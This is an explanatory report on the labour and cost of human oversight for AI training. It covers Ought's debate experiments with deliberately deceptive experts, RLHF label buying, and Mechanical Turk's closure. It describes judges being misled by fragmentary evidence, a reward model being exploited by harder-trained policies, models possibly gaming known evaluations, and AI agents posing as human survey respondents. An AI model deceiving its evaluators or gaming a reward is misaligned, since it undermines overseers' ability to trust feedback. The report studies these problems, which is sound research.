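Irving and Askell named Ought as an organisation already doing this kind of work. Over two months in late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour online sessions. Seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations took part in each, for a total of about 50 hours of participants' time. In most sessions they answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test. Participants saw one small piece of the work at a time, usually for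 90 seconds, and could answer it or pass on subquestions for others.

A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, about twelve times as long. The groups therefore solved only a few of the questions they tried. Ought was confident that participants could learn to solve SAT questions reliably with more practice and time, but it drew no firm conclusion about harder questions.

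Some of this overhead is hard to avoid. Researchers need a task with a known answer to score the result, and the easiest ones to find are those one person can do alone, so researchers have to stop participants from doing that. The extra hours provide evidence about the method but don't produce answers that anyone needed.

Ought found two ways to make better use of participants' time. The 90-second limit had made people frantic, so Ought came to favour limits on how much text each person could read and write. It also added "oracles", people with full background information who directly answered the subquestions from which the researchers would learn least. The other participants could then work on the parts where splitting the question might fail.

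In a parallel project, Relay, people took turns working on a puzzle for ten minutes each, leaving notes for the next person. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a collection of math and programming problems. Ninety-eight people signed up, many of them strangers to one another. They spent about 47 hours on 40 problems and solved four. This is weak evidence about factored cognition, because some participants could not have solved the puzzles even with unlimited time, and Ought could not tell which failures came from splitting the work.

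Stuhlmüller defended keeping the early experiments small. They were meant to improve the design, which changed from week to week, and Stuhlmüller thought scaling up any earlier version would have been a mistake. Most of the 97 hours in the two projects therefore went into learning how to run such experiments.

### Honest and malicious experts

In March 2019 Ought switched from having participants produce answers piece by piece to having them evaluate finished answers that way. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a completed Sudoku. A judgment of which of two answers is better can also serve as a reward for training an AI system, much like a preference comparison.

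In the new experiments, a judge had to answer a question about a review, such as what a music critic thought of an album, but could read no more than 650 characters of it. Two experts who could read the whole review each proposed an answer. One was honest, while the other tried to trick the judge into accepting a plausible wrong answer. The experts could lie about anything except what the review said and where it said it. The judge could ask up to six questions before deciding.

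Each of those questions started a new round. The two experts again gave competing answers, and a different judge, with the same reading limit, had to choose between them. That judge could ask up to six more questions, and the process continued until a judge was ready to decide without asking any. If every judge used all six questions, three levels would produce 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 subquestions.

Real trees were smaller but still hard to finish. Ought describes an extreme case that ran for more than two months, in which 22 participants worked on 195 assignments covering 42 subquestions. The judge at the top never reached a verdict, so the researchers could not record whether the honest expert had won.

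By October 2019 more than 60 participants were working a combined total of over 150 hours a week, three times as many hours as in all seven sessions of 2018. Contractors earned $25 an hour, so 150 hours a week would cost about $195,000 a year, roughly a fifth of Ought's annual spending of about $1 million. Much of the rest presumably went to staff and the software that divided up the work.

Christiano, who donated to Ought and sat on its board, guessed that an hour's work by a very competent contractor who shared Ought's aims did as much good as a donation of $25 to $50, in addition to the wage. If he meant the benefit left over after paying the wage, an hour was worth $50 to $75 to Ought. This is a supporter's rough guess from a post encouraging people to apply for the job, but it suggests that good participants were valuable enough to justify paying them more.

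Ought reported in October that it had not yet shown that this kind of evaluation works reliably. It had hoped that participants would discover good questioning strategies by playing to win, but many of their strategies were too specific to the rules of the game or to music reviews. Ought's staff decided to devise strategies themselves. Participants also made careless mistakes, so Ought planned to give the same piece of work to several people and let them vote.

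To make the question trees small enough to finish, Ought introduced a version of the game in which the two experts agree on one branch to explore and concede the rest. With three levels of questions, a judge's decision then depends on three subquestions instead of as many as 258. This relies on the experts knowing which branch matters, and an honest expert who picks badly may lose an argument they would have won with the full tree.

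### Checking arguments one step at a time

Ought simplified the task for its last experiment of this kind, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). The researchers included Saunders and Stuhlmüller, who had worked together on the Atari oversight experiment. Participants no longer questioned the experts. One expert read a film review, made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and wrote a short argument for the claim. In the longer version, the argument consisted of several subclaims, each supported by quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes that counted against it.

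Each judge then saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. Some judged whether the quotes supported a subclaim, and others judged whether the subclaims, if true, would establish the main claim. The researchers accepted a claim only if every step passed.

The researchers collected 2,722 judgements on 49 claims. Judges who saw a claim with no evidence did no better than chance. With the longer arguments and the most favourable scoring rule, the method accepted ten of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones, so it was right 69% of the time. Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time. Shorter arguments, with quotes but no subclaims, reached 65%, and the researchers could not tell whether the longer ones were really better. The comparison mattered because factored cognition is only useful for hard problems if splitting them further lets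 people handle more.

The 69% figure is probably too optimistic, because the researchers chose the scoring rule after seeing the data. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so the result depended heavily on how the researchers combined the judges' estimates and what threshold they set. Two other reasonable rules gave 59% and 55%. The judges also tended to believe what they read, and their average estimate was above 50% for many false claims.

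One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", and a judge who saw only those words could easily believe the claim. The reviewer was describing immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the evidence for this was scattered through the review and would not fit into a 200-character rebuttal. Under one scoring rule, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight cases they did not notice that evidence for part of the claim was missing. People who see only fragments may find such gaps especially hard to spot.

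The experiment also shows how quickly labour grows with the length of an argument. The longer arguments averaged 4.2 steps and 7.5 judgements per step, so each claim about a one-page review took about 32 judgements. Ought hoped eventually to use arguments with five levels instead of two. If claims kept splitting at the same rate, such an argument would have about 150 steps and need more than 1,100 judgements.

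Accuracy would have to rise as well. A claim is rejected if any one of its steps is, so a true claim with 150 steps has a 90% chance of surviving only if each step passes about 99.93% of the time, assuming independent errors. Judges who disagreed as much as these did would fall far short of that, even with some voting. Researchers could avoid much of the problem by checking only the most doubtful steps, but they would need a reliable way to find those steps.

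Ought called the study exploratory and listed its flaws. Its own employees, who knew the purpose of the experiment, wrote both the claims and the arguments for them. Some participants judged several steps of the same argument, which could give them context they were not supposed to have. The results show that judges with little context can catch some bad arguments about short texts, but not that the method would work on long texts or against experts who had practised deceiving judges.

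### From paid participants to language models

Ought finished these experiments at the end of 2019 and then built Elicit, at first a tool for making forecasts and later an AI research assistant. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) says "human work is too expensive" to explain why it would take automation to make good reasoning abundant, not why the experiments ended.

Ought explained the change more fully in its *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in August 2022. Choosing a task had been about as hard as choosing the method to test. Ought could have used essays, SAT questions, film reviews or forecasts. When an experiment failed, the researchers often could not tell whether the method was at fault or the task needed simplifying. The findings seemed fragile and unlikely to carry over to real use. A product with users gave Ought a clearer idea of which tasks mattered. A larger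 budget for participants would not have solved these problems of experimental design, although cheaper trials would have let Ought try more tasks.

Language models were also becoming good enough to take over some of the work. In 2019 Ought used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to break down questions such as which of a scientist's schools was founded last. The system looked up the parts on Google and got about 30% of the questions right. The much larger GPT-3, released in June 2020, could do many tasks without special training. Byun and Stuhlmüller describe its release in an essay for the OECD about building Elicit.

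Stuhlmüller calls the work on Elicit the natural continuation of the experiments with people. To find out whether a medical study was double-blind, for example, Elicit's designers could have one model look for paragraphs about placebos and another check whether a given paragraph says a placebo was used. They could then try a different way of splitting the question by writing new instructions for the models instead of paying people for another round of work. In 2022 Ought still described models as barely acceptable substitutes for crowd workers, which limited what Ought could learn from the models.

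The research group EleutherAI tested splitting problems into steps with GPT-3. On simple nested arithmetic, the model was right 66% of the time when it worked in separate steps and 15% when it answered directly. With three levels of nesting, the figures fell to 17% and under 2%. Splitting helped at every level, but a mistake in any step made the final answer wrong, as in Ought's long arguments. Arithmetic has known answers and an obvious way to split it, so this test, like the five toy problems of 2018, could not show whether the approach works for messy questions.

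By 2025 splitting tasks had become routine. *Large Language Model Agent* (2025), a survey of AI systems that plan and act, describes it as a basic way to help such systems handle complex problems. Better performance on ordinary tasks can show that splitting a task helps to get it done, but it does not settle Ought's other question, which was whether a judge who sees only fragments can tell an honest expert from a deceptive one.

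*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) argues that human decomposition is hard to scale to complex tasks, and proposes training a stronger AI system to break a task into parts that a human-level AI can easily judge. This would remove most of the labour that made Ought's experiments slow. It would also remove the person whose choices were supposed to bring human values into iterated amplification, so researchers would need another way to check that the parts still add up to what people wanted.

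## Buying preference labels for language models

Researchers at OpenAI were applying the Atari method to text while Ought was paying people to check arguments piece by piece. Atari raters needed only a few seconds per comparison. Comparing two summaries takes longer because the rater has to read both and the original, and a rater who judges an assistant's answers may also have to check facts. Companies bought far more of these labels than the Atari team had, and few have published what they paid.

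### From summaries to a general assistant

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. They collected 64,832 preference comparisons, which took raters thousands of hours. Even at 2,000 hours, each comparison would have taken almost two minutes, nearly 30 times as long as in Atari. To improve quality, raters spent some of that time writing down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the post, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed.

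Raters in an earlier OpenAI project had approved of summaries that the researchers thought were poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their raters on shared examples, answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed those who performed worst. On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

On part of the training data, the majority choice of three raters matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater. If the raters' errors had been independent, the majority would have matched about 81% of the time. The researchers still usually bought one label per comparison, so that the same amount of labour covered more comparisons.

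Adding labels improved the reward model's accuracy slowly. Each doubling of the dataset added about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the size of the model added about 1.8. The last doubling of the dataset, from about 32,000 comparisons to 64,000, required about 32,000 new labels.

Because of the expense, Stiennon and colleagues also could not test whether an hour spent comparing summaries improves a model more than an hour spent writing them. Their models trained on human feedback beat models trained to imitate summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts. Those summaries were free and often mediocre. A fairer test would have spent the same number of paid hours on writing good summaries for a model to imitate, but they called this "prohibitively expensive".

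Labour probably cost more than computing. Training the larger model by reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to running one specialised chip for 320 days. At an illustrative $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $15,000, whereas 2,000 hours of rating at $20 an hour would cost $40,000.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method to almost anything a user might ask. The result was InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. About 40 contractors supplied the feedback:

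| Training stage | Prompts | What raters supplied for each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating demonstrations | 12,725 | A written answer |
| Fitting the reward model | 33,207 | A ranking of four to nine outputs |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | Nothing |

Ranking several outputs at once yields more comparisons for the time a rater spends reading. A ranking of four outputs contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the 33,207 rankings yield between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. These are less informative than the same number of separate judgements, because pairs from one ranking are closely related. When the team shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after seeing the data once. The number of comparisons in a dataset is therefore a poor measure of how much human work went into it.

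Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Free data was a poor substitute for the paid feedback. When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each, raters preferred the full-sized InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time.

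The paper does not give the price of the labels. It reports that the data and all the training runs, including experimental ones, cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on training GPT-3. The final reinforcement learning run used less than 2% as much computation as GPT-3's training. Yet most comparisons still had only one rater "for cost reasons", although raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

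### Why Meta bought its labels week by week

Meta's paper on Llama 2, a family of language models released in 2023, reports more than a million human comparisons. Meta collected them in weekly batches because the reward model could quickly become less accurate as the chat model changed. It wanted labels on the latest version's answers before it trained the next one. The Atari team had spread its labels over each run for the same reason.

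Stiennon and colleagues had already seen the problem in text. As they trained policies harder against a fixed reward model, the summaries improved at first, but eventually the reward model gave higher scores to summaries that people liked less.

Language-model developers use "on-policy" more loosely than it was originally used in reinforcement learning, according to *Preference Data*, a chapter of Nathan Lambert's textbook on RLHF. They mean that the labelled answers come from the current family of models, not necessarily from the exact version in training. Weekly labelling is workable under this looser definition because an answer from last week's model is still similar enough to be useful.

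Collecting on-policy feedback requires paying raters to stay available for weeks or months while the team trains and tests a new model between batches. If a training run fails, the raters either wait or label answers from a model that the team already wants to replace.

Lambert first estimated that Meta had paid about $20 million for the comparisons. *Llama 2 follow-up*, a post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, lowers this to about $8 million because Lambert had confused prompts with turns, the separate exchanges in a conversation, and there were about four turns per prompt. The correction is hard to reproduce, because dividing $20 million by four gives $5 million and the post states no price per label. The $8 million is therefore an informed outsider's guess. If it is right, Meta paid at most $8 per comparison, and the labels accounted for 18% to 40% of the whole project's cost, which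 Lambert estimated at $20 million to $45 million.

Lambert more recently put the price of a smaller contract at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries for six weeks. At $8 per comparison, this would buy 62,500 labels, about as many as the summarisation project used. Buyer and vendor spend the first weeks working out what they want, so Lambert expects the buyer to discard a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones. If a team discards two of six equal batches, each remaining label effectively costs 50% more.

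The buyer hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. A team new to the process may see no improvement by then, and may spend the last weeks collecting labels on a model it does not trust. Lambert thinks developers have probably "wasted" millions of dollars on data that never reached a final model.

These contracts suit large companies better than universities. Vendors have a limited supply of good raters and favour customers with big budgets or well-known names. Buyers must book mathematics or coding work weeks ahead. The standard terms often forbid the buyer from publishing the data, which is a serious problem for academics who want others to check and reuse their work.

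### Cheap labels and inconsistent figures at Skywork

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, report much lower prices. Their team at Skywork AI, part of the Chinese company Kunlun, started from 40 million preference pairs that other groups had already published. Each pair came with a label, often from a model and often unreliable. The researchers used a small number of human judgements to decide which labels to trust:

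1. People checked a sample of pairs to create a trusted set.
2. The team trained a reward model and used the trusted set to find the kinds of pairs it got wrong.
3. The software found similar unchecked pairs, and language models relabelled them after seeing related examples with human labels.
4. After eight rounds of this, reward models and language models sorted the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human work.

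This left 26 million pairs for training. There were fewer than 20 annotators, including some authors who worked without pay. Labeling a pair took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months.

At this pace, nine months (about 39 weeks) gives 78,000 to 117,000 annotations, or 0.3% to 0.45% of the 26 million pairs in the final data, at a total cost of roughly $8,000 to $82,000. Elsewhere in the paper, however, Liu and colleagues write that "fewer than 500K" pairs went through full human checking and that human effort covered "a couple percent" of the final data. Two percent would be 520,000 pairs, which would have taken more than three years to label at the stated weekly pace.

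A count of 117,000 is consistent with "fewer than 500K" but not with "a couple percent." The larger figure may include pairs that already had human labels when the team collected them, but the paper does not explain the difference. A researcher planning a similar project faces large uncertainty, since 500,000 labels would cost between $50,000 and $350,000 at the quoted prices.

The paper's sample budget also exceeds its $50,000 total. It allocates the full amount to 50,000 human labels at $0.50 each and 500,000 model labels at $0.05 each, then adds automatic sorting of several million pairs at $0.01 each. Sorting three million pairs would add $30,000.

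The evidence that the human labels mattered is more convincing. Liu and colleagues repeated the eight rounds using only models to choose and correct the labels. The reward model then averaged about 74 across standard tests, compared with 83 when people were involved. In another experiment, adding 12 million uncorrected pairs to the starting data brought almost no improvement.

The quality of the human work also made a large difference. Human labels raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and two answers, and by 3.2 points when they also had guidelines for each pair, a search engine and language models to consult. A project that buys the quickest possible judgements may therefore get little for its money. The experiments used language models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models might need less human help.

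Skywork's prices are not directly comparable with the $8 ceiling for Llama 2. Skywork's annotators judged existing answers, and software had often checked the factual ones in advance, while Meta needed new conversations with its current model. Skywork's method is a cheap way to clean up old comparisons, but it does not provide feedback on the current model's own answers (on-policy feedback).

### What researchers can do with public datasets

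A researcher with no budget for raters can use labels that someone else has paid for. Lambert names NVIDIA's HelpSteer series, including HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference (both 2025), as the largest recent human preference datasets released for training models. Lambert also calls them the best public examples in *Lecture 8*, from a course based on the book. They are unusual, since as of 2026 no openly released model had come with all of its human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

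With such a dataset, a university group can compare ways of fitting a reward model, measure how accuracy falls when it removes labels, or test whether a language model makes the same choices as people. The group pays nothing for labels, however often it repeats these experiments.

Liu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of about 40 public preference datasets. The model trained on HelpSteer3 averaged 68.2 across seven tests, and the one trained on HelpSteer2 averaged 63.6. The best single dataset gave 69.4, while combining all of them gave 68.9, so simply adding more data did not help. Skywork's main reward model, trained on the cleaned-up pairs, scored 85.8.

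Skywork has also published its reward models. A group can download one and use it to train a policy by reinforcement learning without buying labels. Lambert reports that many new teams now use ready-made reward models or AI feedback instead of human data.

Public data doesn't cover every experiment. HelpSteer's raters judged answers from particular models under NVIDIA's instructions, so a researcher who wants to test other instructions or a newly trained model has to collect new judgements.

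### Does human data cost more than computing?

Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang argue that even the biggest developers now spend more on buying data than on computing. Their 2025 blog post, *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimates that data labelling in 2024 cost about 3.1 times as much as the computing used to train leading models.

To get this ratio, Zhu and Kang added up the revenues of major labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, and divided the total by the computing cost of six models, among them GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The revenues include work for every customer and purpose, even data that buyers later threw away, but the computing costs cover only each model's final training run, leaving out failed runs, earlier experiments and data centre construction. Zhu and Kang acknowledge these omissions. Counting the omitted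 computing costs would lower the ratio, perhaps to well below one, while counting labels produced by developers' own staff would raise it.

Zhu and Kang's estimate of growth is harder to believe. They write that labelling costs rose 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs rose 1.3-fold. Even if the labelling companies took in $3 billion in 2024, an 88-fold rise would put their 2023 total at only $34 million, about four times Lambert's estimate for Llama 2 alone. Zhu and Kang attribute the 88-fold figure largely to Mercor's growth from a very small base, so it may be an average of the companies' growth rates, which would make it a poor measure of growth in total spending.

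They also give two examples of single models, in which they assume that each data point costs $100:

| Model | Data points | Data cost at $100 each | Computing cost | Price at which the two would be equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 | 140,000 | $14 million | $500,000 | $3.57 |
| SkyRL-SQL | 600 | $60,000 | $360 | $0.60 |

The $100 is an assumed price for an expert to write a problem with a checkable answer, which is much harder than choosing between two summaries. MiniMax has not published its labelling costs, and Zhu and Kang priced its data as if people had labelled all of it. The computing figures also leave out the cost of the models the developers started from. Ouyang and colleagues included that cost for InstructGPT, which is partly why they reached the opposite conclusion about data and computing.

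The argument is stronger for a university than for the companies it is about. A university group usually starts from a free model and pays only for the extra training, as in SkyRL-SQL, whose 600 examples would cost more than the computing at any price above $0.60 each. Such a group should plan its labels before its computing, and choose experiments in which many runs can share the same labels. A large company can afford both labels and computing, and can spread the cost of a dataset over several models. It has more trouble finding enough skilled people and having the training ready when their labels arrive.

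### Whether future systems will need more human data or less

*How much alignment data will we need in the long run?*, a 2022 post on the Alignment Forum, discusses the amount of data rather than its price, and gives reasons to expect that less will be needed over time. Larger models learn more from each example, and careful human data may be necessary only in the last few rounds of training. A very capable model might also learn from ordinary text how people evaluate answers, and then need only a few human labels to make that evaluation its goal.

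InstructGPT provides some early evidence that what a model learns from human feedback carries over to other tasks. It followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about code, although its training data contained little of either. Ouyang and colleagues thought this mattered because having people supervise every task a model performs would be too expensive.

The post also gives reasons why the need might grow. Reinforcement learning extracts little information from each reward, and using a larger model may reduce the number of examples needed only up to a point. Training methods in which models do most of the judging could prove unstable. A model may also exploit an evaluation more easily if it has exact information about how people will conduct it. As models take on harder and more specialised work, developers may want people to supervise those tasks directly.

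A large company that needs a great deal of preference data must delegate the labelling, check its quality and guard against people who insert bad labels on purpose. If a small amount is enough, senior staff could examine every example, and the company could even consult the public about individual ones. A university could afford to run complete experiments if they required little data, but would otherwise depend on public datasets or on a company willing to share.

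In the comments on the post, one reader hoped to keep the feedback required under a few hundred hours. The post's author replied that recent RLHF projects had used thousands of hours, and that developers could probably afford 100 times more if necessary, since they would likely accept alignment costs above 1% of their training budget. At $20 an hour, 200,000 hours would cost $4 million, or 1% of a $400 million budget.

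Spending on labels could rise even as their number falls, if each label costs more. Lambert's $8 million would pay for a million comparisons at $8 each or 80,000 expert examples at $100 each. Zhu and Kang's forecast of rising costs is therefore compatible with the reasons the post gives for needing fewer labels.

If a future system needed only 300 hours of feedback, a company could align it for $6,000 at $20 an hour. But a university that wanted to test the method in 60 runs, each with its own on-policy labels, would pay $360,000.

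## The closure of Mechanical Turk and the price of expert raters

For two decades, researchers who could not afford a labelling contract could buy human judgements for a few cents each on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Mechanical Turk stopped taking new customers on 30 July 2026, as The Decoder reported in *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk*. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026), the site closed permanently on 30 September.

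Researchers can still hire crowdworkers elsewhere, but cheap judgements have become less useful. Some raters now get their answers from chatbots, and AI systems increasingly produce work that only an expert can assess.

### How the marketplace worked and why it closed

Customers, whom Amazon called requesters, posted tasks such as labelling a photograph, transcribing a recording or answering a survey. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) puts the usual pay at a few cents per task. At five cents a task, a worker would have to finish one every nine seconds to earn $20 an hour. Amazon's documentation described a workforce of more than 500,000 people in 190 countries. Projects had no minimum size, and requesters paid only for work they accepted.

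Before Mechanical Turk existed, academics recruited students on campus or paid pollsters, Robinson recalls in *Sunsetting the MTurk Toolkit*. Robinson, whose company CloudResearch made software for running studies on the site, writes that Mechanical Turk reduced months of work to minutes and cut costs from thousands of dollars to a fraction of that. AI researchers used the site too, including the Allen Institute for AI, which had workers help build datasets of common-sense knowledge.

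The workers carried much of the risk. *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026) describes mass rejections of finished work, suspensions by faulty algorithms and bans on people who shared an internet address with a family member. Kauffman, who had relied on the site as a full-time job, says most workers she encountered learned of the closure from one another, about a month before it happened.

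Amazon said only that it had made the decision after an assessment. Krista Pawloski, an organiser with the workers' group Turkopticon, told CNBC that Amazon had put fewer resources into the site as competitors arrived. Robinson blames a quality crisis that began in 2018 and that Amazon never dealt with properly. At the peak, thousands of researchers ran studies through his company's toolkit every day, but by 2026 fewer than ten did. Robinson now sells a competing service, but his account fits Pawloski's. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) adds that AI had taken over some of the simple tasks. AI is probably not the whole explanation, because the quality problems began years before ChatGPT.

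Amazon named no official replacement. CloudResearch's *Connect* (2026) directs researchers to the company's own pool of participants. In *What's New*, Osbourne (2026) announced that Prolific, a British platform popular with academics, was offering newcomers a £50 coupon. In *Changes to key digital platforms may impact Nebraska research projects*, Lee (2026) told University of Nebraska–Lincoln researchers who were moving studies to update their ethics approvals. A team that switched platforms halfway through collecting labels would have two groups of raters, and might mistake a difference between them for an effect of its method.

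### Raters who ask a chatbot

Many reports of the closure cited an estimate that up to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used AI. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made the estimate in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. Around 1 June 2023, they paid 44 workers $1 per summary to condense abstracts from a medical journal to about 100 words. They trained a classifier to recognise ChatGPT's writing, using 320 summaries by ChatGPT and 128 that people had written for a study published in 2019. It was 99% accurate in tests.

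The team then ran the classifier on 46 new summaries. It gave 21 of them (46%) at least a 50% chance of being machine-written, and 15 (33%) at least a 98% chance. The published range of 33–46% comes from these two thresholds, but the statistical uncertainty is wider, from 20% to 61%. Keystroke logs gave some support to the classifier, which labelled as human all five summaries typed without any pasting. But the estimate covers a few dozen people doing one task, which the researchers chose partly because it is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot.

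In July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the task on Prolific and estimated that about a third of summaries were machine-written (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). In a second experiment with 720 workers, they asked some not to use AI and showed some the text as an image, so they could not copy it. Together, these measures cut the estimated share of machine-written summaries from 27.6% to 15.9%, but human-written summaries contained fewer of the important keywords when workers were asked directly not to use AI.

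By 2025 Prolific and Mechanical Turk had come to differ widely in suspected AI use. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on both. They suspected AI use when someone copied survey text and pasted in a longer passage from elsewhere, pasted at least once per open-ended question, or admitted using AI. By these criteria, they suspected four of 50 people on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk (84%), but they could not confirm their suspicions. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected AI use, but 29% of participants then gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy.

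Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, had much better evidence for Prolific. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers who used it at least weekly, and matched them to 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. The workers had used ChatGPT for only 1% of the submissions, and the share did not grow over the period. About 68% of them had used it for a submission at least once, but the 5% who did so most often accounted for 64% of the cases. The rate of AI use could be higher, because most of these workers also used other chatbots, though it could be lower among people who use ChatGPT less. Even so, AI help was probably much rarer in ordinary studies on Prolific than the summarisation experiments suggested.

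About half of the AI-assisted submissions included a choice, a rating or another short fixed answer. Prolific's detector for AI-written answers covers only free text, so it cannot detect when a rater follows a chatbot's advice in choosing an option in a preference comparison. Researchers paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 in which the instructions clearly banned AI.

Suppose a team wants to know how often a model's preferences match people's, and the true figure is 70%. If 1% of the raters' answers actually come from the same model, the measured agreement rises only to 70.3%. If 46% do, it rises to about 84%, and the team may conclude that it no longer needs human raters.

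### Checks for AI and their effect on price

Some software can complete an entire survey without a person. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), from Prolific and several universities, looked for such agents among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They detected them in 11–16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere. Most looked like old-fashioned scripted bots.

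Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detection tool. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who showed in 2025 that AI agents could pass as survey respondents, objected that outsiders cannot test the tool, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. Another research team found much higher rates in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, where between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed AI tests, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Inattentive people may account for some of those failures.

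Ordinary attention checks, such as a question that tells the reader which option to select, no longer help much against AI agents. Prolific introduced a check for AI-written text in May 2025. In February 2026 it added one that looks for non-human behaviour throughout a study, according to its chief executive's open letter, *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026). Prolific also verifies participants' identities and refunds twice the price of a response if the check detects an agent.

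Screening raises the price of the answers that remain:

**cost per usable answer = (pay + cost of checking) / share of answers kept**

Xu and Malkin paid $1.25 for each response to the short survey, whether or not they suspected AI use. If a research assistant on $20 an hour spent one minute checking each response, that would add 33 cents. A usable response would then cost $1.72 on Prolific, where 46 of 50 would pass, and $9.70 on Mechanical Turk, where eight of 49 would. For 5,000 usable responses, the totals would be about $8,600 and $48,500, before platform fees. The price rises further if the check wrongly rejects honest answers, and some of the "usable" answers are not human if it misses dishonest ones.

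Gordon and colleagues likewise found that firms with their own panels of participants charged more per response but were the cheapest once the researchers applied quality standards. At the strictest standard he cites, Bradley puts the cost per good respondent at $8.26 for these firms, compared with $74.43 elsewhere. Prolific runs such a panel, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but Xu and Malkin's data support the same conclusion.

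### When a layperson cannot tell which answer is right

Checks can show that a person gave the answer, but not that the person knew enough to give a good one. Almost anyone can say which of two jokes is funnier, but if two answers propose different doses of a drug, a layperson may have little basis for choosing between them except how confident each one sounds.

A researcher could try to make up for this by asking many laypeople and taking a majority vote. Take the expert from the earlier cost example, whose ten-minute judgement costs $18.33, and suppose that it is right 90% of the time. Laypeople who earn $20 an hour and take equally long cost $3.33 each. If their errors are independent, matching the expert takes the following number of votes:

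| Chance that one layperson is right | Votes needed for about 90% accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | $10 |
| 70% | 9 | $30 |
| 60% | 41 | $137 |
| 55% | 163 | $543 |
| 50% | No number is enough | – |

In this example, laypeople cost less than the expert if they are 80% accurate, but more if they are 70% accurate. Real votes would probably be less accurate than those in the example, since raters' errors are often correlated. If laypeople are right less than half the time, adding votes makes the majority less accurate.

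As models improve, more tasks move down this table. Crowdworkers could judge summaries of Reddit posts for OpenAI in 2020, but they often can't do the work that AI companies now buy. Specialists write medical cases, legal questions and mathematics problems meant to be too hard for a model, then correct the model's answers, according to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* (What doctors and lawyers earn by training AI), an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS. Even experts find this difficult. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who works for the labelling company Surge AI, devises problems that he is sure no model will solve for two years, but ChatGPT answers them in half an hour.

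Debate before a lay judge is one attempt to avoid paying an expert for every verdict. Most developers currently pay for the experts.

### What experts earned in 2026

Advertised rates tend to be higher than what people typically earn, so it helps to keep the two apart. Except where the table gives a date, the figures come from Dagens PS, which published them in mid-2026 or later:

| Work | Hourly pay | Type of figure |
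|---|---|---|
| AI trainers across the industry | $31 | Average that Mercor compiled from job sites |
| Experts at Mercor | $111 | Average, from Mercor's website |
| Doctors at Mercor | $110–250 | Advertised |
| Lawyers at Mercor | $60–150 | Advertised |
| Civil rights attorneys | Up to $400 | Advertised, October 2026 |
| Condensed matter physicists | $170 | Advertised, October 2026 |
| Software engineers | Up to $120 | Advertised, October 2026 |

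Brendan Foody, chief executive of Mercor, which recruits specialists for AI developers, gave Fast Company a slightly higher average of about $125 and said that demand was three to four times what Mercor could supply. The October rates come from a Bloomberg report summarised in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Dagens PS gives no hourly rate for Surge AI, which has hundreds of thousands of gig workers. PYMNTS also reports that experts now make up 30% of Prolific's participants, so the shift to expert raters has reached a platform that many academics use.

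General raters earn far less than specialists. In November 2025 Mercor ended a project that paid thousands of contractors $21 an hour and offered them a new one at $16, according to VnExpress' *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*. Another company advertised at least €26 an hour for labelling in Swedish, but workers reported earning as little as €3.

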